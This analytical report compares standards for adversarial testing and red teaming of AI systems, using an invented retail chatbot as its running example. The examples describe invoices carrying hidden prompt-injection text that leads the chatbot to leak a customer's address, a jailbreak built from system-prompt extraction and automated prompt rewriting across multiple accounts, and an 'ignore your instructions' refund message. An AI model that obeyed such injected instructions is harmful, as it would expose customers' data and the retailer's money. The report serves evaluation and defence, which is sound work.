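ISO/IEC suggest estimating likelihood from factors such as the quality of the requirements, staff capabilities, system complexity and historical information. These factors work well for accidental faults, but the likelihood of an attack also depends on what attackers could gain and how easily they can try again. A company that considered only the suggested factors might rate a doctored invoice as unlikely because nobody had reported one yet.

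Companies can choose a risk treatment other than testing. ISO/IEC write that accepting a risk, transferring it or preparing a contingency plan is sometimes more effective. A retailer could accept the risk of doctored invoices, record the decision, and arguably comply without trying any attacks.

If the retailer does decide to test, it can do so at six levels. Data quality testing and model testing are specific to AI, while the other four come from ordinary software testing:

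| Test level | What a tester might check on the retailer's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Unit | Whether the code that extracts text from a PDF works |
| Data quality | Whether the data used to adapt the model contains false refund rules |
| Model | Whether the language model on its own obeys hidden instructions |
| Integration | Whether the file filter passes its warnings on to the chatbot |
| System | Whether uploading a doctored invoice makes the finished chatbot leak an address |
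| Acceptance | Whether staff and customers find the chatbot acceptable |

The system level takes in the parts that ETSI's TR 104 066 leaves out, such as the file filter and the chatbot's permissions.

ISO/IEC also call it essential to monitor a model in production by periodically repeating the initial model tests. Because the tests stay the same, they would catch a harmful update but not a new kind of attack.

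### A missing definition of adversarial testing

The specification does not define "adversarial testing" or any other term containing "adversarial". It defines a test type as testing that focuses on a particular quality of the system, and gives security testing as an example.

According to ETRI, a South Korean research institute, the specification includes adversarial testing, along with tests for bias and for drift, the decline in a model's performance as conditions change. ETRI is in a good position to know because its researcher Jeon Jong Hong proposed the specification and edited it with Stuart Reid, a software testing specialist. Adversarial testing is most likely in the clause on specialist model tests, which covers all such tests in only about two pages and so has little room for detail on attacker budgets.

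ETRI defines adversarial testing as generating inputs "intentionally designed to deceive the AI model", and elsewhere describes it as "using input value changes". Like the definition in the CEN-CENELEC draft, these descriptions fit an altered photograph better than a jailbreak.

CEN and CENELEC are preparing the standards meant to support the EU AI Act. ETRI therefore goes too far when it also writes that the specification creates the verification and certification methods the Act requires for high-risk systems.

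On the four-step scale, the public text of TS 42119-2 does not mention adaptive attacks. Human testers rank as "mentioned", since the introduction refers to both manual and automated testing. Attacker effort can also rank as "mentioned", because ETRI describes risk-based testing as setting "the testing approach and effort" by priority. But the priorities only rank the risks and don't set a minimum effort, so a team could follow them by spending two hours on its worst risk and one hour on the next.

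### From risk register to test record

The doctored invoice shows how the process works in practice. The scores and test cases below are invented, but the steps follow ISO/IEC's method.

1. The retailer goes through the areas in which ISO/IEC group AI risks: processes, AI functions, model, data, inputs and outputs. Under inputs, it enters in its risk register that hidden text in an invoice could make the chatbot send out a customer's address.
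2. It rates the likelihood as 3 out of 5 and the severity as 4 out of 5. Multiplying them gives an exposure of 12, one of the highest in the register.
3. It installs a filter and plans a security test of the whole system. ISO/IEC warn that treating one risk can create another, so the retailer adds a new entry for genuine invoices that the filter might reject.
4. The tester sorts hidden instructions into four groups (white text, tiny text, text in another language and text inside an image) and prepares one file for each.
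5. The tester uploads the four files, watches what the chatbot sends out, and fills in the record.

| Entry in the test record | Content |
|---|---|
| Risk | Hidden instructions in an invoice, exposure 12 |
| Level and type | System test, security |
| Technique | Equivalence partitioning |
| Coverage | 4 of 4 groups (100%) |
| Expected result | The chatbot sends no address |
| Actual result | No address sent in four uploads |
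| Verdict | Passed |

An auditor could trace this record from the risk to the result and find nothing missing. But if each file has an independent 5% chance of working on each upload, uploading the four files once each would have only a 19% chance of revealing the weakness. Uploading each file 25 times would raise that chance to over 99%, although coverage is 100% in both cases.

Equivalence partitioning is a poor fit for language models because it assumes that one input in a group can stand for the rest. That is reasonable for refund amounts in a payment system, where the software applies the same rule to 51 euros and 5,000 euros. A language model, however, may ignore one instruction hidden in white text and follow another that differs by a few words.

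### The red-teaming draft

ISO/IEC registered the red-teaming project, TS 42119-7, on 15 April 2025. The document is meant to provide "technology-agnostic guidance for conducting red teaming assessments on AI systems" and to apply to every type of AI system. The planned contents include terminology, objectives and attack vectors, methods for planning and carrying out an assessment, and procedures for reporting findings. The methods are to follow the 29119 processes "as appropriate".

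The scope does not mention adaptive attacks, attacker effort or human testers, though the planned methods could still cover all three. The scope provides only for guidance and recommendations, whereas TS 42119-2 also provides for requirements. If the committee keeps that wording, the finished document could recommend practices in each of these areas but not require them.

DIN, the German standards body, still lists the ISO/IEC project as an approved work item. The joint working group in charge combines SC 42, the AI committee, and SC 7, the software engineering committee. ETRI's Jeon is the editor of this part too, and ETRI gives December 2027 as the target date.

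ISO (2026) explains that after an International Standard is registered, the committee first studies a committee draft. Once its members reach consensus, the text becomes a draft International Standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote. A final draft must then pass a second vote with the same threshold.

ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI, took four years to develop. Work began in 2022, and ISO/IEC took comments on a committee draft until March 2024. The draft International Standard (ISO/IEC, 2025) was open to public comment until July 2025. ISO/IEC registered the final draft in March 2026 and published the standard on 14 October (ISO/IEC, 2026).

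Technical specifications have a shorter route to publication because they skip the draft International Standard stage. The vote on the final draft of TS 42119-2 ran from June to August 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and ISO/IEC published the specification in November. Even so, the specification took more than five years of work in total, according to ETRI.

### Singapore's proposal for generative text systems

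TS 42119-8 is meant to cover how to assess the quality of systems that take text prompts and produce text. SmartCitiesWorld reports that Singapore proposed the project, building on testing tools and trials by its Infocomm Media Development Authority. Experts discussed it at an SC 42 meeting in Singapore in April 2026. Organisers expected more than 35 national bodies to attend. ISO/IEC still list the project at its first stage, although a working group has prepared a draft.

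The proposal is more detailed than the red-teaming scope. In it, ISO/IEC describe red teaming as a "dynamic process" that uses "human/model ingenuity" to probe a system. Adaptation and human testers therefore both count as "mentioned", but a test in which one model attacks another would also fit the description.

On testing effort, the proposal calls for a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" and says the document will not directly provide, for example, a minimum number of prompts. Yet it also aims to make results comparable, which is hard if suppliers try very different numbers of prompts. The document is also meant to cover good documentation practice, and the committee could use that part to ask suppliers to state how many prompts they used.

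The proposal also aims for reproducibility, which may conflict with adaptation. A second laboratory can easily repeat a fixed benchmark, but two good red teams will probably try different things. The proposal treats benchmarking and red teaming as complementary and plans to explain the limits of each. This is sensible as long as suppliers report the two results separately.

The proposal also limits red teaming to safety tests with prompts, excluding data poisoning, model inversion and wider penetration testing. SmartCitiesWorld's definition of red teaming as ethical hackers simulating cyberattacks is therefore broader than the proposal's. For the retailer, the scope clearly includes asking the chatbot how to forge a receipt. It is less clear whether it includes the doctored invoice, where the harm comes from sending an address to a stranger rather than from the text of an answer.

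### Verification and robustness

TS 42119-3 is part of the "Testing of AI" series but deliberately excludes testing. It covers simulation, evaluation and formal methods, which prove properties mathematically. ISO/IEC (2025) write in the first final draft that this kind of analysis "complements but does not involve testing". They mention adversarial examples as a sign that a model can be unstable when its input changes slightly. The three questions hardly apply to the document, though its methods can suggest more cases to test.

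National bodies voted on that draft between July and September 2025, and it went back to the committee in October. ISO/IEC (2026) have since issued a second final draft with the same scope.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still in preparation, and ISO/IEC (2025) released a draft for comment in December 2025.

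Under the draft of part 3, developers first specify the changes in input, or perturbations, that the system should withstand. They should describe and justify the intensity of these perturbations, and they "shall" define and justify thresholds for acceptable performance. They also have to test meaningful combinations of perturbations and repeat the assessment during operation, at a frequency that depends on the risk. For example, testers of a speech recognition system designed for the German spoken in Germany could measure how much performance drops with background noise or with Austrian speakers.

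This comes close to requiring a stated perturbation budget, which many of the other documents lack. However, it does not set or limit the attacker's effort, and the draft's life cycle clauses do not mention human attackers.

Statistical tests that use random noise can also give a misleading picture of attacks, because attackers choose their changes deliberately. The toy fraud detector from the account of projected gradient descent, with weights of 4 and −2, blocked a fraudulent payment with a score of 0.8. If random noise shifts each feature by up to 0.15 in either direction, with all shifts equally likely, the payment gets through only when the score falls by more than 0.8, which happens in about 0.7% of cases. The detector would therefore comfortably pass a test with a threshold of 95%. But an attacker with the same limit can choose the worst combination of shifts, and projected gradient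 descent found one in two steps.

The last clause in the draft's contents list is called "Measuring adversarial robustness", so the committee evidently treats attacks as a separate matter. The standard's usefulness for adversarial testing will depend largely on whether that clause requires testers to search for the worst case, and for how long.

### Security threats in ISO/IEC 27090

SC 27, the information security committee, wrote ISO/IEC 27090 to inform organisations about threats specific to AI, their consequences, and how to detect and mitigate them. The information security firm IsecT writes in *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026) that the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each.

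A page that explains an attack, its consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it has little space for testing. None of the main clauses IsecT lists is about testing, and the published scope does not mention adaptation, attacker effort or human testers. The standard is more useful for filling a risk register than for planning the tests that follow.

IsecT also notes that the standard covers threats to the owner of an AI system, but not people who misuse the system to learn harmful techniques. In the retailer's case, it would cover the doctored invoice, but probably not a customer who wants instructions for forging receipts.

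### Can a process standard prevent weak tests?

The best argument for a process standard is that it can cover attacks nobody knew about when the committee wrote it. When OWASP expanded its prompt injection entry to include instructions hidden in audio, a company using the 29119 process could add the new risk to its register without waiting for a new edition of the standard.

Documents that describe particular attacks become outdated faster. In *AI security standard 27090*, IsecT complains about ISO's slow processes and points out that work on the standard began in the year ChatGPT appeared. The newest source in ETSI's TR 104 066 was three years old when the report was published. Advice to leave a type of attack to human testers can also become outdated quickly, as UK AISI's automated method for universal jailbreaks showed.

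The same flexibility lets a company document a weak test perfectly, as with the four uploaded invoices. Such a record is still better than an undocumented test, because an expert who reads it will know that four uploads are too few. But this helps only if an expert sees the record, and many buyers will see only a statement that the supplier tests in accordance with ISO/IEC standards.

Risk-based testing can also reinforce a mistaken judgement. A company that considers an attack unlikely will test for it lightly and probably find nothing. At the next review, that clean result becomes part of the historical information that supports rating the attack as unlikely. Only an outside attacker, or a tester with a much larger budget, could then expose the mistake.

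A process standard can reasonably omit attack names and fixed numbers because they go out of date. That reason doesn't apply to a requirement to record the testers' effort, knowledge and adaptation, which would be relevant even to attacks not yet invented.

Details of the testers' effort would fit naturally in the red-teaming draft, which is to include procedures for documenting findings. The committee would have to apply those procedures to unsuccessful attempts as well, because readers most need to know how hard the testers tried when a report has no findings. In September 2025, ISO/IEC registered an SC 27 project that takes a different approach to effort by defining an attack potential table for image recognition.

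## Security evaluation standards that grade attacker effort

Standards for other kinds of products already quantify attacker effort. The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) are rules for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards and operating systems, and their evaluation method assigns points for how hard an attack is. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers attacks on biometric sensors such as fingerprint readers and face recognition cameras, and a certification programme that builds on it sets how many attacks a laboratory must try.

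### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

In a Common Criteria evaluation, the developer chooses how strong an attacker the product should withstand, and an evaluator then tries to break it. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board publishes a free version of the evaluation method, ISO/IEC 18045, as *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). The two versions have the same content, according to the board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024).

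The evaluator calculates an attack's potential by scoring five factors and adding up the points:

| Factor | What it covers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | General skill with this type of product | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
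| Knowledge of the target | Information about this particular product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Hardware and software | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

The window of opportunity depends on the length of access to the product and the number of samples. "Easy" means less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples, and "moderate" means less than a month and fewer than a hundred.

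The total determines which of five vulnerability-analysis levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, the product can still meet:

| Points for a successful attack | Attack potential | Highest level the product can meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

A single attack can decide the result. For example, a product evaluated for AVA_VAN.5 fails if an attack worth 21 points breaks it.

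The level also affects how the evaluator looks for weaknesses. At the two lowest levels, the evaluator needs to know the flaws that appear in security bulletins and mailing lists. From AVA_VAN.3, the search includes conference papers and university theses, and from AVA_VAN.4, the evaluator must examine the product's design documents using a method planned in advance. An evaluator who works from these documents will develop attacks adapted to that product.

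However, the score measures the effort behind an attack that somebody has found. It doesn't set how many hours the evaluator has to spend looking, so a product could pass because its evaluator was slow or unimaginative. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board relies on national authorities to monitor evaluators' knowledge and experience. The European standard EN 17640, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), addresses the problem more directly. It defines skill levels for evaluators and estimates the work for each task, so that a certification scheme can plan an evaluation of fixed length.

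The Board's own worked example shows that scoring is not always straightforward. A terminal accepts PINs of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7654. In the worst case the user chooses four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 − 14 = 5,026 possible PINs. An attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, which takes about 42 hours because the terminal allows 60 guesses an hour. The Board gives this attack 1 point and describes it as below Basic, although Basic starts at 0 in the table. The example also assumes "easy access", which should add a second point. Neither slip changes the result, because the terminal fails every level.

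### An invented jailbreak with three scores

Suppose a student wants the retailer's chatbot to explain how to forge a receipt, but a filter on the chatbot's answers blocks the explanation. She has followed jailbreak forums for a year. On the first day, she gets the chatbot to reveal its system prompt. On the second, she uses a coding assistant to write a program that rewrites failed prompts and tries them again. The retailer allows 50 messages a day per account, so she opens ten accounts and sends 4,000 messages over the next eight days, and one of them works on the tenth day.

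Three evaluators could reasonably score this attack as follows:

| Factor | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Ten days: 2 | Ten days: 2 | Ten days: 2 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 | Expert, because her program creates new attacks: 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Restricted, because the system prompt is confidential: 3 |
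| Window of opportunity | Unlimited, because anyone can open an account: 0 | Moderate, for eight days and ten accounts: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard, because anyone can use a coding assistant: 0 | Specialised, because she needed her own program: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 5 | 13 | 19 |
| Attack potential | Basic | Enhanced-Basic | Moderate |
| Highest level met | None | AVA_VAN.2 | AVA_VAN.3 |

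Evaluator B's sum is 2 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 13, one point short of Moderate. If the student had needed 15 days, the time would have scored 4 instead of 2, and the chatbot could have met AVA_VAN.3.

B probably follows the definitions most closely, since the Board counts "more extensive attack scripts or programs" as specialised equipment. C may be counting the system prompt twice, because the elapsed time already includes the day spent extracting it. A has a good point about the equipment, though. The definition makes sense if writing such a program takes effort, but a coding assistant now does most of that work.

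Part of the problem is the scale, which scores anything under a day as 0. The time UK AISI's red teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to hours, but the time score would stay at 0. The basic model also leaves out attacks that depend on an unlikely chance event, although an evaluator may use chance to justify a different rating. Many jailbreaks work only on some attempts, so evaluators of chatbots would constantly have to consider this exception.

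The Board acknowledges that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting to suit the technology. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, makes such an adjustment, for example, by treating access to samples and the window of opportunity as separate factors. A table for chatbots could divide the first day into hours and give points for the number of messages and accounts. That would settle the disagreement over the student's window of opportunity, but evaluators would still have to judge her expertise.

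### Error rates for fake fingerprints

Holding a gelatine finger to a fingerprint reader, or a mask to a camera, is a presentation attack. ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO, 2023) describes an attack type by the object the attacker uses, whether the attacker wants to pass as somebody else or avoid recognition, how closely anyone supervises the sensor, and how the attacker interacts with it.

Objects made in the same way from different people's features form a species. Ten gelatine fingers made with one recipe from ten people's prints belong to one species, and fingers made of wood glue belong to another. The main measure is the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), which testers calculate separately for each species:

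APCER = presentations of one species that the detector classifies as genuine ÷ all presentations of that species

If a detector mistakes 6 of 150 gelatine fingers for real ones, its attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) for gelatine is 4%. ISO also defines an APCER for a given attack potential, which is the highest rate among the attack types, or species, at that level. This combines a success rate with a grade for effort, so a supplier could report that no attack type it tested at Basic potential succeeded more than 4% of the time.

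ISO gives an example of why an average over all species would be misleading. Testers present ten species 100 times each to two systems. The first detects every attack with nine of the species and none with the tenth, so it averages 90%. The second detects 85% of the attacks with each species. The first has the better average, but an attacker who learns about the tenth species can get past it every time. A chatbot that ignored nine kinds of hidden instruction and always followed the tenth would have the same problem.

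Biometric testing also has many of the difficulties that people raise about testing language models. According to ISO, testers could easily define tens of thousands of species of fake fingerprint, so no set of them is representative. A small change to the hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. Results depend on the tester's knowledge and experience, and another laboratory may not be able to reproduce them. ISO published a standard anyway, which suggests these difficulties don't rule out standardised testing. Even so, a low rate applies only to the species and testers involved.

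### A certification programme with fixed numbers

ISO's general standard leaves room for programmes to set their own numbers. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, certifies biometric components for logging in without a password and face verification for remote identity checks. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) fixes the size of the attack test:

- 15 people enrol in the system.
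- The laboratory chooses 14 species of attack, six at Level A and eight at Level B. Four of the eight must be tailored to the product's technology.
- It makes one object per species for each person, or 210 in total.
- It presents each object ten times, which gives 150 presentations per species and 2,100 overall.

FIDO uses a metric similar to APCER, but it counts an attack as successful only if the whole system accepts the attacker as the enrolled person. Login components are certified at two grades. The stricter grade allows each species to succeed in at most 7% of attempts, or 10 out of 150, and the other allows 15%, or 22 out of 150. For remote identity checks, the limit is 7% for each species and 4% across all species, or 84 out of 2,100 attempts.

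These rules answer most of the questions that the AI documents leave open. The amount of testing is mandatory, so a vendor can't get a certificate after trying only three masks. A laboratory operator must carry out the attacks and log every attempt, with the time, the tester's identity, and the expected and actual outcome. The four tailored species require some adaptation, although the laboratory doesn't have to redesign an attack after it fails.

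An attacker's budget can also be set in money. iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) lists the testing laboratory's terms for a Level 2 test of whether a system can tell a live person from a fake. The test allows $300 of material per species, or type of fake, and uses five species and ten people. At most 1% of its 750 presentations may succeed. The attacks typically involve silicone, latex or resin masks, or 3D animation software. A chatbot test could similarly limit the cost of running an automated search for attacks.

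FIDO's numbers would need to change for a chatbot. If a jailbreak works on 0.5% of attempts, a test of 150 attempts would miss it nearly half the time. The pass mark also depends on how often an attacker can try. FIDO requires remote face verification systems to allow at most five transactions. If a mask has a 7% chance of working each time, an attacker has about a 30% chance of getting in within five tries. With the same 7% chance per message, an attacker who could send the retailer's chatbot 50 messages a day would succeed on about 97% of days.

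### The argument for prescribing effort

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a critical review listed in ETSI's further reading, provides some of the best evidence for prescribing effort. It covers six red-teaming exercises, mostly by AI companies, and 104 research papers. It describes practice up to early 2024, before the large contests in hijacking AI agents.

Reported testing effort ranged from about 30 to 50 minutes per task in crowdsourced exercises to six to seven months of red teaming before release at two companies. The time limits led some participants to keep attacking the same area because it was easy to get harmful answers there, so harder areas may have gone untested.

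The papers also differed in what they assumed an attacker can do. Some researchers assumed an attacker who can only type prompts, while others assumed one who can poison the training data or has enough computing power to search for adversarial text. Feffer and colleagues found no agreement on who should do the testing and no standard for reporting it. Companies usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what their expert teams cost.

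A required minimum amount of testing would make such results easier to compare. If every supplier had to test for at least 40 hours with two experienced people, a buyer could reasonably prefer the chatbot that took longer to break. Suppliers would also no longer benefit from stopping early.

Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions for red teams, including how much computing power is available, whether the exercise has a time limit, and whether the team's resources match a real attacker's. They also want every report to state the resources used, but they don't propose a minimum. A standards committee would find it much easier to agree on a disclosure requirement than on a minimum, and readers would still be able to tell a 40-minute test from a six-month one.

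When NIST asked for public comments on red teaming, even firms experienced in testing generative AI wanted more concrete guidance, according to Feffer and colleagues.

### Objections to prescribing effort

Attacks on chatbots become easier very quickly. The student's jailbreak scored 13 points from evaluator B, but if she posts the prompt on a forum, the next person can use it within minutes, without skill or equipment, so the same attack scores 0 or 1. The Common Criteria partly allow for this. The Board notes that freely shared tools can reduce the expertise an attack needs, and evaluators assessing a product assembled from evaluated parts need to re-examine old weaknesses if new technology has made them much easier to exploit. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) says that evaluators should repeat the search for public vulnerabilities if 30 days or more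 have passed before the final report, which may be far too long for a chatbot.

The most serious objection to a certificate with a points score is that the score could be out of date before a buyer reads it. This is a weaker objection to recording effort. A report could give dated figures for the effort needed to find a jailbreak and the effort needed to reuse it. The first figure would help a retailer estimate how soon somebody might find another jailbreak, and the second would show how urgently the retailer needs to block this one.

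Models also change more often than fingerprint readers do, and a laboratory can't spend weeks attacking every update. A sensible compromise would be to repeat automated attacks after every change and bring in specialists at set intervals, or when the automated results get noticeably worse. A standard would need to specify the effort for both automated and specialist testing, which is more complicated than FIDO's single set of numbers.

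Developers can train their systems to pass a fixed test. FIDO requires laboratories to give vendors the attack recipes "well in advance of testing", so a vendor can practise on the same kinds of masks. This seems fair to vendors, but it makes a pass weaker evidence that the system would reject other masks. A chatbot developer could likewise tune a filter to known test prompts.

That is a strong argument against prescribing particular attacks, but not against prescribing effort. A standard can require 40 hours of work by people who have studied the filter and let them choose the prompts, so the developer has no list to train on. FIDO's history also suggests that the required numbers can be revised. In 2021 it reduced the number of people in the attack test from 25 to 15 and raised the number of Level B species from six to eight, and in 2023 it added deepfake videos.

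Skilled human testing is hard to reproduce, and two good testers may find different jailbreaks in the same 40 hours. Common Criteria evaluations have the same problem. When evaluators come across a possible weakness through experience, the Board accepts that their approach is "not reproducible" but requires them to document it so that others can check the conclusion. A standard for chatbots could adopt the same rule.

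Another risk is that suppliers treat the minimum required testing as the most they need to do. Under the Common Criteria, according to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security, evaluators don't have to test for weaknesses that would take more than the chosen attack potential to exploit. This limit controls costs, but a supplier required to test for 40 hours may likewise stop after 40 hours, even if the testers are close to finding a weakness. Feffer and colleagues also cite a warning that treating red teaming as an audit can make people less willing to share known weaknesses. A company that fears losing a certificate has good reason to keep testers away from its weakest feature.

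On balance, the objections apply much more strongly to fixed attacks and lasting certificates than to a required minimum amount of work, and they barely apply to a requirement to declare the work done.

### Proposals since 2025

As of 2025, the field had not settled on a method for red teaming. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on work at Microsoft and offers eight lessons, but acknowledges "many open questions" about how to run such exercises. It emphasizes attacking complete systems rather than models alone, which fits the Common Criteria, where the product under evaluation can include many components.

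*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises AI red teaming for ignoring decades of security practice and concentrating on technical weaknesses in models. That criticism supports borrowing from older standards. But the paper also treats red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that goes beyond manual or automated testing by technical people. A points table that could grade the student's jailbreak would be little use for grading a discussion about whether the retailer's chatbot should be able to approve refunds.

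In September 2025, ISO/IEC registered a project for an attack potential table for image recognition. Of the standards projects, it comes closest to extending the Common Criteria's scoring to AI. Image recognition is easier to start with than chatbots because testers can limit how much an attacker may alter the picture.

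## One chatbot tested to the minimum under each document

Suppose a supplier builds the retailer's chatbot, which reads uploaded PDFs and can issue refunds, and wants to spend as little as possible on adversarial testing. The supplier also wants to name seven well-known documents in its brochure without saying anything false. The tests below are invented, but each fits the wording of its document.

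### Four documents the supplier can only say it used

The NIST taxonomy, ATLAS, the OWASP Top 10 and ETSI's TR 104 066 set no requirements, so nobody can conform to them. The supplier can only say that it used them or followed their advice.

Under the NIST taxonomy, the supplier could type one message telling the chatbot to ignore its instructions and refund 5,000 euros. If the chatbot refuses, the supplier can write "tested for NISTAML.018" in its brochure. Claiming to have followed the taxonomy's recommendations would be riskier, because the taxonomy advises evaluating defences against strong adaptive attacks, and that advice applies to the chatbot's file filter, which is a classifier.

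The supplier can use ATLAS just to pick techniques for a threat model, without attacking anything. To mark indirect prompt injection as tested, it would have to upload one invoice containing a well-known hidden instruction.

Meeting the OWASP Top 10 takes slightly more work, because its 2025 entry on prompt injection recommends regular tests of trust boundaries and access controls. The supplier could do this by uploading the same invoice once a year and using the chatbot's own account to request 5,000 euros from the payment system.

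Another supplier could run a serious test and say that it followed the same OWASP advice. LatticeFlow, a company that evaluates AI systems, lists the advice as a control alongside an automated evaluation. A program identifies the chatbot's purpose, then tries each attack strategy in a library over a conversation of several turns. A judge classifies each conversation as hijacked or not.

The supplier could use metamorphic testing from TR 104 066 by running the chatbot once on the doctored invoice and once on a clean copy, then comparing its actions.

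### Three documents with requirements

A supplier can claim conformity to EN 304 223 if it meets every "shall" provision. The testing provisions would require it to analyse the threats, re-run evaluations on the language model, and test the chatbot as part of a security assessment. ETSI doesn't require the re-run evaluations to concern security, so an accuracy benchmark might be enough. For the assessment, an employee could paste in a few old jailbreaks or, if the assessor is lenient, only scan the web server.

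However, ETSI's provision 5.1.2-6 also requires that the chatbot have only the permissions it needs on other systems, and that the risks of those permissions be assessed. A supplier that takes this seriously will limit refunds in the payment system, which may protect the retailer better than the minimal test does.

Under TS 42119-2, the supplier could accept the risk of doctored invoices, document ordinary tests of whether the chatbot finds the right orders, and arguably claim conformity without attempting any attacks.

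The minimum under OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* depends on the level the supplier claims. OWASP assigns customer-facing AI to Level 2 and recommends at least that level for most production systems, but a supplier can claim only Level 1. The details here come from a partly Japanese edition of a draft chapter, *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*. The draft predates version 1.0, so OWASP may since have changed the wording or numbering.

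At Level 1, the draft requires developers to run a version-controlled suite of red-team prompts, jailbreak probes and checks for disallowed content on every model update or release. Read literally, the plurals require only two of each, so six prompts would be enough. Models with high-risk functions also need an evaluation against known attack techniques. Level 2 adds automated measurement of how often the model produces harmful content, with an alert if the rate worsens beyond a set threshold. It also requires developers to tune their detectors on representative sets of clean and adversarial inputs, which would be hard to do with six prompts.

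This is the most demanding minimum of the seven, mainly because the supplier has to repeat the tests with each release. But if the supplier aims only for Level 1, it could use the same seven attacks (six old prompts and one doctored invoice) for all seven documents, though it would still have to meet the requirements that don't concern attacks.

### The three questions side by side

The table uses the four-step scale and cites the supporting passage for each entry. The entries for TS 42119-2 are based on the freely available text and ETRI's description. AISVS has two rows because its entry for adaptation depends on the level.

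| Document | Attacks adapted to the defences | Attacker effort | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Recommended (chapter on predictive AI) | Mentioned (typical number of queries in black-box evasion) | Mentioned (evaluation of generative models) |
| MITRE ATLAS | Mentioned (AI Attack Staging) | Mentioned (remarks on queries) | Mentioned (Manual Modification) |
| OWASP Top 10 | Not mentioned (LLM01:2025, seventh measure) | Not mentioned (same measure, which leaves "regular" undefined) | Not mentioned (same measure) |
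| OWASP AISVS draft, Level 2 | Not mentioned (no such test below Level 3) | Not mentioned (11.1.2 sets only when to repeat tests) | Not mentioned (chapter 11) |
| OWASP AISVS draft, Level 3 | Required (11.2.4 and 11.6.4) | Not mentioned (chapter 11) | Not mentioned (chapter 11) |
| EN 304 223 | Not mentioned (5.2.5-1 and 5.2.5-2) | Not mentioned (same provisions) | Recommended (5.2.5-2.1) |
| TR 104 066 | Mentioned (Carlini/Wagner attack) | Mentioned (stop criteria and query ratings) | Not mentioned (whole report) |
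| TS 42119-2 | Not mentioned (free text) | Mentioned (risk-based testing) | Mentioned (introduction) |

No document requires or even recommends an amount of testing. The table's only "required" entry applies at AISVS Level 3, which OWASP intends for cases such as critical infrastructure, regulated industries and high-value targets. A shop's chatbot would normally fall under Level 2, where the supplier can leave out adaptive attacks.

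The Level 3 requirement is also weaker than it looks. Under 11.2.4, adaptive attacks serve to confirm "no measurable robustness loss across releases", so a chatbot that is hijacked in 40% of scenarios both before and after an update passes. Whether a loss is measurable also depends on the size of the test. With 20 attempts per release, a rise from two successes to four doubles the success rate but could easily be chance.

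The steps in the table can't be added up into a score. "Recommended" for the NIST taxonomy means that the taxonomy gives good advice, but following it is voluntary. The requirements of EN 304 223 bind anyone who claims conformity, but none covers adapting attacks to a defence. A buyer could combine the two by asking a supplier to conform to EN 304 223 and to use independent testers who study the filter and then redesign their attacks. The buyer would still have to set the number of hours or attempts.

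### How much a clean result proves

Seven attacks will almost certainly miss a rare weakness. If each attempt at an attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an attack that works once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%.

| Attempts | Chance of finding an attack that works once in 1,000 attempts | 95% upper bound on the success rate if every attempt fails |
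|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.7% | 35% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3% |
| 300 | 26% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.03% |

The last column uses the same formula in reverse. If all n attempts fail, the upper bound is the success rate p at which this would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For 300 attempts, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), which is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, except for very small tests.

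A bound of 1% still allows a serious weakness. If an attack works 1% of the time and each customer can send 50 messages a day, an attacker has nearly a 40% chance of succeeding on the first day. After seven clean attempts, the supplier can't rule out an attack that works one time in three.

More attempts need not take long. If each upload takes ten seconds, a program can make 3,000 of them in a little over eight hours. An attacker can also automate attempts, and can make 1,000 a day by sending 50 messages from each of 20 accounts.

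### Where the calculation stops working

The formula holds only for independent attempts of the same kind. The industry coalition CoSAI, in *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), notes that identical models can produce different outputs depending on the temperature setting (which controls randomness), the random seed and the earlier conversation. If a supplier switches the randomness off and uploads one file 300 times in fresh conversations, it will probably see the same result every time, so the 300 uploads amount to one useful attempt.

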